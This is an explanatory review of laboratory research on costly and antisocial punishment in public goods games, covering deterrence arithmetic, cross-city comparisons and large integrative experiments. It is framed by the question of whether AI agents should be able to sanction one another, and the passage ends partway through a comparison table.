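# Costly punishment, antisocial punishment and norm enforcement by AI agents

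## What is costly punishment, and how do experiments measure it?

Costly punishment means giving up something of one's own to make another group member worse off. For more than thirty years, economists, psychologists and biologists have run small experiments with real money to find out when it keeps a group cooperating and when it does damage. Their results now bear on whether AI agents that act among other agents should be able to sanction them. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), language-model agents (large language models that choose actions over several steps) haggled on behalf of employees over books their owners wanted to give away. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economy in which agents deal with one another too fast for direct human oversight. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adds a sanction by letting agents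 report one another. A reported agent can lose its place and all later rewards. Researchers on cooperative AI would want such a power to have an asymmetric benefit, meaning that it helps cooperative agents more than exploitative ones. The experiments on people give some reason to hope that it would and some reason to doubt it.

Definitions of punishment vary between disciplines. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, start from a biological definition in which the victim of a cheat accepts a loss to harm the cheat, who then cooperates more, so that the punisher gains overall. Experimental economists count any case in which a person pays to reduce someone else's earnings, whatever the motive or outcome. They also call this peer punishment, because individuals decide on it alone. In institutional punishment, an authority or an agreed procedure imposes the sanction.

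### The public goods game

Most of the evidence comes from the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for money, and simultaneously decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who gave nothing. A contributor therefore gets back only 0.4 of each token given, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. A player who wants only money should keep everything, whatever the others do. If all four do this, they end with 20 tokens each, but if all four give everything, they end with 32. A free rider is a player who contributes little or nothing and shares in what the others provide. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann et al., 2008) used these numbers with students in 16 cities.

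In the version with punishment a second stage follows. Players see what each of the others gave and may then assign punishment points. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target, a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:3. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, write out the payoff in general form, and with the numbers above it becomes:

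earnings = 20 − c + 0.4C − p − 3r

Here c is the player's contribution, C is the total contribution of all four players, p is the number of points the player assigned to others, and r is the number of points the player received. No one in the group receives the fees or fines, so experimenters look at the group's earnings after subtracting them (net earnings) as well as at contributions.

Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, attribute the 1:3 ratio to convention. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used an early and much-copied design in which each point removed ten per cent of what the target had earned in the first stage, and the punisher's fee rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten points on the same person. A single point therefore took 4.4 tokens from a free rider who had earned 44, but 2.4 from a contributor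 who had earned 24. Because the same fee does more harm to free riders, this design biases the experiment towards finding that people punish them. A flat ratio removes that bias, and most of the arithmetic below assumes one.

If every player cares only about money, and all of them know this, the punishment stage should change nothing. In the last round a punisher pays and gains nothing later, so nobody punishes. Players who foresee this have no fine to fear and contribute nothing. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Nikiforakis and Normann point out that this prediction holds however large the fine per point. Any punishment in the laboratory must therefore have some other source, such as anger, a sense of fairness, rivalry or error. The punishment stage gives all players the same capability to punish, but their choices show that their propensities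 to use it vary a good deal.

### A worked example and the condition for deterrence

Suppose three players give 20 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The three contributors end with 24 each, and the free rider, who also kept his own 20, ends with 44. If he had contributed 20 too, everyone would have ended with 32, so he gained 12 tokens by free riding and each of the others lost 8.

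Now the contributors assign him five points between them. He loses 15 tokens and ends with 29, three fewer than he would have earned by contributing. Four points would have left him with 32, the same as contributing, so five is the smallest number that makes free riding less profitable than contributing. The contributors also pay 5 tokens in fees, so the group's net earnings for the round fall by 20, from 116 to 96. That is more than the 80 it would earn if nobody contributed, but well below the 128 of full cooperation. The group would avoid this loss if the threat of punishment were enough to make him contribute. If he contributes all his tokens in later rounds, the group earns 12 more per round than it did when he was free riding unpunished, and it needs two such rounds to recover the 20 tokens.

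The general condition comes from looking at one token at a time. Let F(c) be the fine, in tokens, that a player expects after giving c. If he gives one token more, he loses that token, receives 0.4 back from the project, and saves the difference between the two fines:

change in earnings = −1 + 0.4 + [F(c) − F(c + 1)]

This is positive only when the bracketed term exceeds 0.6. To make full contribution the best choice at every step, fines must fall by more than 0.6 tokens for each token contributed. At a 1:3 ratio, this requires more than one punishment point for every five tokens withheld.

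The threshold is always 1 minus the return per token, regardless of group size. In *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, Putterman, Tyran and Kamei used groups of five and a return of 0.3, so the penalty had to exceed 0.7 per token. They replaced individual punishers with institutional punishment, an automatic schedule of fines whose terms the members chose by vote. Members could even vote to fine contributions to the project.

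The effect of punishment depends on how it changes with a player's contribution, as well as on how large it is. If players took 15 tokens from anyone who gave nothing and punished no one else, the free rider in the example would give only one token. He would keep 19 and receive 24.4 from the project, for a total of 43.4.

Punishing contributors is a more serious problem, because a fine deters free riding only to the extent that contributing helps a player avoid it. Suppose the fourth player gives all 20 tokens and the others take 15 from him anyway. He ends with 17, whereas a free rider paying the same fine would have ended with 29. Free riding therefore earns 12 tokens more, just as it did when nobody could punish, and the group has lost 20 tokens to punishment. Each punishment point that a full contributor expects to receive adds one to the number needed to deter a free rider. If contributors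 typically receive two, free riders must receive more than six before giving everything beats giving nothing.

These calculations assume that the target foresees the fines correctly and cares only about money. Real players also react to the disapproval a fine conveys, and may feel ashamed or insulted. The condition is a benchmark for the incentive, but it is not enough to predict what people will do.

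### What counts as antisocial punishment

Herrmann et al. classify each act of punishment by comparing how much the target and the punisher contributed. They call it punishment of free riding if the target gave less than the punisher, and antisocial punishment if the target gave as much or more. This rule uses only the two contributions and requires no guess about motives, so it is easy to apply consistently. Other researchers write of "spiteful" or "perverse" punishment, sometimes meaning punishment of someone who gave at least the group's average.

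The two yardsticks can classify the same act differently. Suppose the four members of a group give 2, 6, 14 and 18 tokens, an average of 10. If the player who gave 2 fines the player who gave 6, the act is antisocial by the first yardstick, because the target gave more than the punisher, but it counts as punishment of free riding by the second, because the target gave less than the average. If the player who gave 18 fines the player who gave 14, the act is punishment of free riding by the first yardstick and antisocial by the second, because the target gave less than the punisher but more than the average.

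The choice of measure makes little difference when comparing cities. Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, applied both measures to the data from the 16 cities and found that the two resulting shares of misdirected punishment correlate at 0.93. The choice matters more for single acts. In the more cooperative cities, about 90 per cent of the punishments of below-average contributors came from someone who had given more than the target. In the less cooperative cities, the figure was about 75 per cent, so roughly a quarter came from people who had given no more than their targets and counted as antisocial. These antisocial punishments tended to precede a rise in the target's contribution, whereas antisocial punishment of targets who had given the average or more tended to precede a fall.

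Equal contributions cause another difficulty, because the definition of antisocial punishment includes fining someone who gave the same amount. If two players both give nothing and one fines the other, the fine counts as antisocial even though its target is a complete free rider. It also counts if both players gave 20. Cheung (2014), in *New insights into conditional cooperation and punishment*, found remarkably few cases of antisocial punishment aimed specifically at higher contributors, which is evidence against reading the whole category as hostility to do-gooders. How much of it is hostility depends on how many targets gave more than their punishers.

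Classifying a punishment as antisocial also doesn't establish the punisher's motive. Someone who gave 12 may fine someone who gave 14 in the hope of getting 20 next time, and Herrmann et al. acknowledge that some antisocial punishment has this aim. Sylwester and colleagues add that in 12 of the 16 participant pools, receiving antisocial punishment was not negatively correlated with contributions in the following rounds. A high rate of antisocial punishment is a warning sign for cooperation, but judging whether a particular act was harmful requires knowing how much each person gave and what the target did next.

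### Fixed groups, reshuffled groups and anonymity

Whether punishment can repay the punisher depends on whether they meet the same players again. Fehr and Gächter ran their game for ten rounds under several conditions. In the Partner condition, the same four people stayed together throughout. In the Stranger condition, the computer divided 24 people into new groups of four before every round. A player's chance of having the same three companions in consecutive rounds was well under one in a thousand, but the chance of meeting at least one of them again was better than one in three. Players could not recognise each other, so they could not tell when this happened. To rule out repeat meetings, the experimenters added a Perfect Stranger condition, in which no two people met twice.

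In a fixed group, punishing a free rider can raise the punisher's own later earnings. If five punishment points turn a free rider into a full contributor, each of the other members earns 8 more tokens per round from then on, which more than covers the fee of 5 tokens. When groups are reshuffled, that gain goes to whoever is grouped with the punished player next. Punishment among strangers is therefore better evidence that people punish for reasons other than their own later earnings. Fixed groups better show how punishment affects cooperation over time. Nikiforakis and Normann chose them because participants in earlier experiments had punished more often when their groups stayed together.

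All three teams also hid the punisher's identity. Players learned how many points they had received but not from whom, and some designs shuffled the order of players on the screen each round so that nobody could build a reputation. This keeps the measurement clean, but it also suppresses counter-punishment, which is punishing someone in return for a punishment received and happens readily outside the laboratory. A player who wants to retaliate can only guess whom to target, so a feud, a chain of punishments and counter-punishments between the same parties, can hardly start. Raihani and Bshary raise a further doubt about how far laboratory results carry over. Outside the laboratory, people can withhold help from an offender, expel him or walk away, and participants without these options may punish more than they otherwise would.

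### Who pays for the punishment?

If one of the three contributors in the earlier example pays for all five points against the free rider, she ends the round with 19 tokens, less than if nobody in the group had contributed. The other two contributors keep their 24 tokens. They are called second-order free riders because they contribute to the project but leave the cost of punishing to someone else. Price et al. (2002) state the problem in evolutionary terms. Punishment is itself a public good, so each potential punisher has an incentive to let others provide it, and those who leave it to others should end up better off than those who punish.

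The severity of the problem again depends on the grouping. Suppose the group is fixed and the punished free rider gives all 20 tokens in the next round. Over the two rounds, the punisher earns 19 + 32 = 51 tokens and her fellow contributors earn 56. If nobody had punished and the free rider had kept free riding, each of the three would have earned 48. The punisher would have earned more if another contributor had punished instead, but she still earned more than if nobody had. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and Raihani and Bshary think it often describes punishment better than a pure public good does. Among strangers, the punisher's 32 tokens in the second round don't depend on whether she punished, so the fee is simply a loss.

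One proposed remedy is to punish people who fail to punish, but this raises the same problem again, since somebody must pay for that punishment too. It also seems to be rare in practice. In *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable*, Fu, Ji and colleagues gave participants the chance to punish others for failing to punish and saw no evidence that they used it for that purpose. Cooperation still improved as much as it did with a single punishment stage, so people evidently did not punish free riders out of fear of being punished for not doing so.

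## Does the option to punish raise cooperation, and does it leave the group better off?

In most laboratory groups, people contribute more once they can punish one another. This does not necessarily leave the group with more money, because fees and fines reduce the earnings that the extra contributions produce. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions rose at once, but the gain in earnings took several rounds to appear.

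### Contributions with and without punishment

Fehr and Gächter ran their sessions in Zurich in early 1996 with 112 students from subjects other than economics. Each student played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without it. Some sessions began with one condition and some with the other, so the same people served as their own comparison. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

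| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers (reshuffled every round) | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners (fixed) | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The last round matters most for theory, since a player who cared only about money would neither contribute nor punish there. Yet 82.5 per cent of partners gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. One group of four went from no contributions to full contributions. Two of the ten partner groups fell short, finishing at averages of 13.5 and 10.5 tokens.

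In the session where strangers played the first ten rounds without punishment, contributions had fallen to about 2 tokens by the tenth. They jumped in the eleventh, when the option to punish was introduced, and climbed to 13 by the twentieth. Nobody had yet been fined when contributions first jumped, so the strangers must have expected fines. Groups that lost the option cut their contributions immediately.

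Part of this difference could have come from what players were able to see. They saw what each member had given in the rounds with punishment but only the group's total in the rounds without it, and people might give more when others can see their contributions. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two extra sessions in which players saw every contribution but could not punish, and contributions were no higher than when players saw only the total.

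### Fining people one will not meet again

People also paid to fine others when they could not profit from it later. Fehr and Gächter found that contributions and punishment did not differ significantly between the Stranger condition and the Perfect Stranger condition, where no two people met twice.

Fehr and Gächter tested this again in an experiment published in 2002. Sigmund writes in *Punish or perish?* that participants played six rounds without punishment and then six with it, in new groups each round so that no two players met twice. Contributions fell over the first six rounds and rose over the next six. The gap was small at first, as players gave slightly more than half of their money without punishment and close to 60 per cent with it. Most of the difference developed as the rounds were repeated.

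Anger is a plausible reason for these fines. In the longer version of their first paper, Fehr and Gächter report that free riding aroused strong negative emotions among cooperators, which grew stronger the further a free rider fell below what the group was giving. They argue that such emotions make the threat of punishment credible. Other players could work out that someone who punished only to earn more money would never punish in the last round, but they have more reason to expect punishment from someone who punishes out of anger.

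The fines also rose as a player's contribution fell further below the others' average, as deterrence requires. Each token of shortfall drew about 0.42 more punishment points among partners and about 0.24 among strangers. Giving more than the average had no systematic effect on the fine. Each point removed a tenth of what the target had earned in the first stage. For a partner who had earned 30 tokens, withholding one more token cost about 1.25 tokens in additional fines and brought in 0.6. For a stranger who had earned 27, it cost about 0.65, barely more than the gain. That may help to explain why most partners converged on full contribution while strangers never settled on a common amount. In the strangers' last round with punishment, the most frequent contribution, 15 tokens, accounted for only 14 per cent of choices.

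Fehr and Gächter also found that partners who were fined after giving less than everything raised their contribution in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. Strangers did so in 78 per cent of cases, by 3.8 tokens. Raihani and Bshary think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because many people give more when their companions give more. A low contributor in a generous group might therefore have given more without any fine. When researchers working with pairs of players accounted for this tendency, punishment had no additional effect, and in some experiments it made the target less cooperative.

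The objection is a reason not to read the 89 and 78 per cent as the effect of the fines, but it doesn't affect the comparison between conditions, in which the same people gave two to three times as much when punishment was possible. That comparison doesn't show how punishment raised contributions. Some of the increase may come from players who give more after being fined, some from players who contribute to avoid a fine, and some from conditional cooperators who see that others are now contributing.

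### Sanctions with and without talk

The participants in Zurich could not speak to one another. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) had already examined what happens when people can. Its game modelled a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, in which whatever one user takes is lost to the others. People cooperate in this game by limiting what they take, whereas in the public goods game they cooperate by giving. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly, some could only sanction each other in every round, and some talked once and could then sanction each other in every round.

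Groups that could only sanction managed the resource better than groups that could neither talk nor sanction, but fees and fines more than used up the improvement. Talk alone helped a good deal. Groups that could talk first and sanction afterwards kept much more of what they gained, because they had an agreement to enforce and seldom needed to use sanctions. These results were presented as evidence against the old view, which goes back to Hobbes, that promises are worthless unless an outside authority will enforce them.

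Fehr and Gächter note that the earlier experiment differed from theirs in an important way, because the same people stayed together for a number of rounds they did not know in advance and each could build up a reputation. Punishing could therefore serve the punisher's own interest. Its results are good evidence about whether sanctions help a group, but unlike those from the Stranger condition, they cannot separate punishment driven by anger or fairness from punishment driven by calculation.

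### From contributions to net earnings

In the Zurich experiment, groups with the option to punish at first earned less than groups without it. Partners with the option earned more from the fourth round on, but strangers did so only in the last two rounds. Fehr and Gächter report that by the final round the option raised earnings by roughly 20 per cent for partners and 10 per cent for strangers.

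Under the payoff formula, each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total, so the difference in last-round contributions alone would have raised partners' earnings by about 41 per cent and strangers' by about 29 per cent. Fees and fines therefore took about half of the partners' potential gain and two-thirds of the strangers', even in the last round.

The option to punish also shifted money between players. Fehr and Gächter classed players as free riders if they contributed nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. These players made up 20 per cent of partners and 53 per cent of strangers. When punishment became possible, their earnings fell by 16 per cent among partners and 24 per cent among strangers, because they paid more in fines and contributed more. They would have lost more if the rest of the group had not also raised its contributions, which benefited the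 free riders too.

Punishment costs a group little when it works as a threat, because a fine costs money only when someone imposes it. If everyone believes the threat and nobody tests it, the group pays nothing. In the earlier example, one punished lapse cut the group's earnings for the round from 128 tokens to 96. If that happens only every tenth round, the group still averages almost 125. With rewards for contributing, the group has to pay most often when cooperation is going well.

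The difficulty is making the threat credible. The immediate jump in contributions suggests that many players believed it from the start, but others test it, and contributors then have to pay for the fines that convince them. Fehr and Gächter attribute the early losses to this, since partners contributed less in the first rounds than they did later, and so punished each other more. Contributions in the comparison groups were still falling during those rounds. A longer game gives players more rounds to recover the initial cost.

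In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. The option to punish raised contributions in both, but it raised average net earnings only in the 50-round games. Once groups had established cooperation, they rarely punished, so the cost per round became negligible. An experimenter who stops after ten rounds may therefore measure the cost of establishing a norm but miss most of the earnings that follow.

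The effect of punishment on a group's earnings also depends on the fee-to-fine ratio. Nikiforakis and Normann varied the fine imposed by each token of fee from one token to four, and contributions rose as fines became stronger. With strong fines, groups came close to full contribution and earned more than groups without punishment. Below a certain strength, contributions still declined over time and the option to punish left the group poorer.

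The earlier example suggests why weak fines fail. To deter the free rider, the others must take more than the 12 tokens he gains:

| Fee-to-fine ratio | Points needed | Total fee paid by punishers | Total loss to the group, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| 1:2 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| 1:3 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1:4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

Making fines stronger than 1:2 hardly changes the group's total cost of successful deterrence, but mainly reduces the punishers' share of it. At 1:1, the three contributors must spend 13 tokens between them to deter anyone. If they are willing to spend only 5, they lose those tokens and deter nobody.

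*Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2008) examined how the burden of punishment falls on individuals. Pairs of people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. In some sessions they could also pay to punish. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned most punished least. That correlation partly reflects luck, because someone paired with a persistent exploiter loses money and has more occasions to punish, so she would probably have done badly anyway. Players in a pair also know who punished them and can retaliate, which was almost impossible in the anonymous Zurich groups. Still, the result fits the second-order free rider problem.

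### The average across studies

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 effect sizes from experiments on rewards and punishments and found that punishment raised cooperation by about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium to large effect by the conventions of psychology. This figure doesn't measure whether groups had more money after paying for the punishment.

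*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) raises two possible weaknesses of meta-analyses. First, if null and negative results tend to go unpublished, a pooled average will exaggerate the benefit of punishment. Second, studies differ in group size, payoffs, instructions and participants all at once, so nobody can tell from the published record which of these differences explains why punishment helped in one laboratory and did harm in another. The literature is large enough for this to matter, with more than 2,500 papers according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026).

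### Varying fourteen features at once

Alsobay and colleagues ran one very large experiment instead of many small ones, published in *Science* in April 2026. They recruited 7,100 people online, nearly all through Prolific, and recorded 147,618 decisions, made up of 102,343 contributions, 15,471 punishments and 29,804 rewards. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. Each member received 0.06 to 0.7 tokens for every token contributed, and each token a punisher spent removed one to four tokens from the target. The researchers also varied whether members could chat, reward each other or see one another's earnings, whether punishers remained anonymous, and whether players knew how long the game would last.

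The contribution rules also varied. Players either could give any amount or had to give everything or nothing. Their tokens started either in their own account, so they had to opt in to contributing, or in the common fund, so they had to opt out.

The researchers paired each game that allowed punishment with one that was identical except that it did not. In the first wave, they spread 320 conditions evenly over the space of possible designs and ran each about once, which covered many designs but gave a noisy result for any single one. In the second wave, they drew 20 new pairs of conditions at random, announced them in advance, and ran each condition 8 to 12 times. They left out games spoiled by server failures or a shortage of players, six first-wave games in which contributing could not raise the group's earnings, and one in which the players had set up a system of mutual rewards. They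 kept the other results whether or not they were statistically significant, which avoids the usual publication bias.

Contributions rose in both waves, from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment in the first and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. These gains are modest compared with those in Zurich. Publication bias could explain some of the gap, but a simpler reason is that groups in the large experiment already contributed nearly three-quarters of their money without punishment, whereas strangers in Zurich contributed less than a fifth. A group that already cooperates well has less to gain from punishment and can still lose money on fees and fines.

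To compare earnings across such different games, Alsobay and colleagues scored each group on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything, both without punishment or reward. The group of four in the running example scores 0.75 when its single free rider goes unpunished, and 0.33 in the round in which the others give him five points. On average, punishment lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second. Chance could just about explain the second drop. Together, the two waves don't support the idea that punishment usually makes groups richer, at least in games of up to 30 rounds.

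The averages conceal large differences between designs. In the first wave, the effect ranged from a loss of 44 per cent (0.78 to 0.44) to a gain of 43 per cent (0.56 to 0.80), but most conditions had run only once, so the researchers had to merge similar ones into 20 clusters to obtain these figures. The second wave is the better guide because it used repeated trials. Its effects ranged from a loss of 44 per cent (0.72 to 0.40) to a gain of 29 per cent (0.63 to 0.81). Even this range is probably too wide. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that a little over a third of the variation between conditions reflects real differences and the rest is sampling error, and the highest and lowest of twenty noisy estimates tend to be extreme partly by chance.

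### Which features predicted gain or loss

The differences between designs can be partly predicted, so they are not only noise. Alsobay and colleagues fitted a regression model to the first wave, using the design features, their pairwise combinations, and the earnings of the matching group without punishment. They then used it to predict how groups with punishment would fare in the second wave. It explained 53 per cent of the variation, relative to a baseline of always guessing the first-wave average. They also gave the task to 500 laypeople and 53 academics, six of whom had published on public goods games. The average forecasts of the laypeople and of the academics were hardly better than the baseline, and none of the 553 individuals beat the model. With only 20 cases to predict, the model's margin over the academics is uncertain. But the academics did no better than the laypeople, which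 suggests that knowing from the literature which factors matter does not tell a person how they combine.

To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much its prediction error rose. Shuffling communication raised the error most, by 60 per cent. Contribution framing came next at 18 per cent, followed by whether players could give part of their endowment, the length of the game (11.5 per cent), whether players saw each other's earnings, and the availability of rewards (4.6 per cent).

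Communication consistently improved the results of punishment. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people who can chat agree on what each should contribute, which makes arbitrary or vengeful fines less likely. They also suggest that chat helps people coordinate their fines, so that one free rider does not receive three times the fine needed while another is not fined at all. The experiment did not test these explanations. Rewards and a higher return on contributions also consistently helped, though the effect of the higher return was too weak to improve the predictions much.

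The effects of other features depended on the setting. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could communicate, and this effect was smaller when they could see each other's earnings. Perhaps contributors get discouraged when they see free riders and non-punishers earning more, or perhaps visible earnings make it easier to identify punishers and retaliate against them. Starting the tokens in the common fund improved the results of punishment when players could withdraw any amount, but worsened them when players had to withdraw all or nothing. Visible earnings made the improvement smaller and the harm larger. No existing theory predicted this pattern, and it needs replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

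The cost and strength of fines, which economists have studied extensively, added almost nothing to the accuracy of the model by Alsobay and colleagues. Nikiforakis and Normann varied the fine over the same range and found that its strength mattered. These results could both be right. Nikiforakis and Normann changed only the strength of the fine, in small groups that could not talk. Alsobay and colleagues compared designs that differed in a dozen other ways, and those differences may have had more influence than the fine. They also acknowledge that their model may have picked up chance patterns in the first wave instead of the true effect of fine strength. A designer who concluded from the model that the ratio of a fine's strength to its cost can be ignored would be relying on weaker evidence than the controlled experiment provides.

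Gächter, Renner and Sefton showed that over 50 rounds a group can recover what it spends on establishing cooperation. In the large experiment, additional rounds brought no such benefit unless people could talk. Its longest game lasted only 30 rounds, so it does not contradict the earlier result, and many of its groups were larger than those in the classic experiments. But it does suggest that time alone may not be enough. If members never agree on what each owes, a longer game can just give them more rounds in which to fine each other. Ostrom and colleagues found in one kind of game that sanctions work best when people have first agreed on what to enforce, and the new evidence shows the same across a wide range of designs.

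The researchers do not offer their ranking of features as a guide to policy. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the study's two lead researchers, told MIT Sloan that such games are a long way from settings like vaccination or recycling, and that a policymaker should run a similar experiment in the relevant setting. Alsobay and colleagues also varied the rules while drawing on much the same pool of participants throughout. Earlier research found that the effect of punishment varies considerably between societies, and how a game's rules interact with the people who play it remains largely unexplored.

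## Where do people punish cooperators, and what does it do to cooperation?

In some cities, students punished high contributors about as heavily as low contributors, and the option to punish raised cooperation little or not at all. The main evidence is an experiment by Herrmann et al. with 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and social background in 16 cities. The students played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

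### One game in sixteen cities

Antisocial punishment occurred in every city, but the amount varied greatly. Students in Boston spent the least on it, followed by those in Melbourne and Nottingham. Students in Muscat spent the most, followed by those in Athens and Riyadh. Spending on the punishment of free riders varied much less. The table runs from the city with the least antisocial punishment to the city with the most, and shows average contributions out of 20 tokens:

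| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
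| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

When students could punish each other, contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the endowment in Athens to 90 per cent in Boston. Without punishment the range was much narrower, and students in Muscat, Minsk and Dnipropetrovsk gave more than students in Boston. The option to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston but left them unchanged in Muscat.

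When punishment was possible, contributions rose in 11 of the 16 cities, with increases that were at least weakly significant, and did not change significantly in the other five. Comparable experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found a rise. Herrmann et al. found that cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions when punishment was possible (rank correlation −0.90) and smaller increases from punishment (−0.76). A rank correlation compares the order of the cities on two measures, and is −1 when one order exactly reverses the other.

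### How fines on contributors weaken fines on free riders

Herrmann et al. also estimated how much each punishment point raised the next-round contribution of players who had given less than their group's average. The estimate was positive in 15 cities but statistically significant in only 11. It tended to be smaller in cities with higher average antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.87).

The deterrence condition suggests why. In this game, giving one more token pays only if it lowers a player's expected fines by more than 0.6 tokens. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens to fine someone who had given at least 11 tokens less than they had, and 0.96 to fine someone who had given 1 to 10 less. Suppose a player's three companions each give 20. If he gives 5, he can expect to lose about 25 tokens in fines, and if he gives 15, about 9. Giving the extra ten tokens costs him 6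 but saves him 16 in fines. If his companions fined both contributions equally, he would lose 6 tokens by giving more.

Two other things may contribute to the correlation. Herrmann et al. suggest that students in some cities felt less ashamed when others fined them for giving little. Low contributors also tend to move towards what their companions give, whether or not anyone fines them, and they had further to move in cities where companions gave a lot.

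In *Who punishes?*, Andrews (2024) reanalysed the same data by looking at how much each target gave, without comparing it with the punisher's contribution. In 14 of the 16 cities, people who gave more received less punishment. In the other two, Riyadh and Muscat, the size of the contribution made no significant difference. But punishment fell by only about 0.05 to 0.10 tokens for each additional token contributed. If that is the amount each companion spends, and each token spent removes three, then three companions take 0.45 to 0.9 tokens less from a player who gives one more. The threshold of 0.6 lies inside that range, so people can punish free riders more heavily than contributors and still leave free riding more profitable.

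Andrews also found that in many cities contributors were no more likely to punish than free riders, who gave nothing. Free riders fined some full contributors, but they fined one another more often. Fines between free riders also count as antisocial punishment, so a city's total of antisocial punishment does not measure only hostility to cooperators.

### Revenge, civic norms and the rule of law

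Players who have just been punished cannot tell who punished them, but can guess that it was someone who contributed more. To test for revenge, Herrmann et al. examined whether players who received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, holding constant what the punisher and the target had contributed. Across all the cities combined, these players clearly spent more. The effect was strong in seven cities, weak in two, positive but possibly due to chance in six, and slightly negative in one. Some groups may punish more freely than others, which could explain part of this pattern. Revenge is still a likely motive in most cities, though probably not the only one.

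Differences between societies also predicted who got punished. In the World Values Survey, residents of many countries rate how justifiable they find tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Where residents condemned these more strongly, students punished free riders more and contributors less. Herrmann et al. also used an index of the rule of law, which combines measures of the police, the courts, contract enforcement and crime. A stronger rule of law was associated with less antisocial punishment, but not significantly with the punishment of free riders. They concluded that informal sanctions work best alongside good formal institutions and are a poor substitute for them.

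The statistical support for this link is weaker than it looks. The analysis of antisocial punishment covered 19,850 decisions, but the 16 cities are in only 15 countries, and everyone in a country has the same score for civic norms. Herrmann et al. treated each group of four as an independent observation, which makes a relationship between countries look more certain than data from 15 countries can justify. Antisocial punishment also varied with several other national characteristics, including how individualistic a society is. With so few countries, nobody can tell which of these characteristics matters, or whether they all reflect some other factor.

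### What causes what?

Fines on contributors may have reduced contributions, which would explain the correlations across cities. But the same correlations would appear if failing cooperation made people quarrelsome, or if mutual distrust caused both low contributions and antisocial punishment. In the first round with punishment, before anyone had paid a fine, students already gave less in the cities that later had more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.78). They may have expected to be fined for contributing, or expected others to contribute little regardless of the fines.

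Herrmann et al. compared groups within the same city, which removes differences between countries. Across 273 groups, with first-round contributions held constant, each additional point of average antisocial punishment went with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower over the remaining nine rounds. The figure was 2.2 tokens when groups in different cities were also compared. National differences may therefore explain part of the relationship but not all of it. The comparison still doesn't prove that antisocial punishment reduces contributions, because it wasn't randomly assigned to groups.

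In the experiment in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, the researchers set how common cooperation was. Players punished cooperators more when cooperation was common. If low cooperation caused antisocial punishment, they should have punished cooperators more when cooperation was rare. This makes it more plausible that antisocial punishment lowers cooperation in the 16 cities. However, this experiment used pairs of players rather than groups of four.

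### The same students in a different game

Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, varied the game and kept the population constant. They ran the experiment in Valencia because earlier experiments in southern Europe had found a lot of antisocial punishment. They randomly assigned 116 students to one of two games. Both had groups of four, 50 tokens per player, and 20 rounds without punishment followed by 20 with it. In the ordinary public goods game, each token contributed paid 0.5 tokens to every member. In the weakest-link game, which resembles a team that can move only as fast as its slowest member, everyone received twice the smallest contribution in the group.

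| | Public goods game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Public good provided, without punishment | 41% of maximum | 53% of maximum |
| Public good provided, with punishment | 60% | 83% |
| How often players fined someone who gave less | 48% | 34% |
| How often players fined someone who gave more | 33% | 8% |
| Share of possible earnings gain achieved, without punishment | 41% | 46% |
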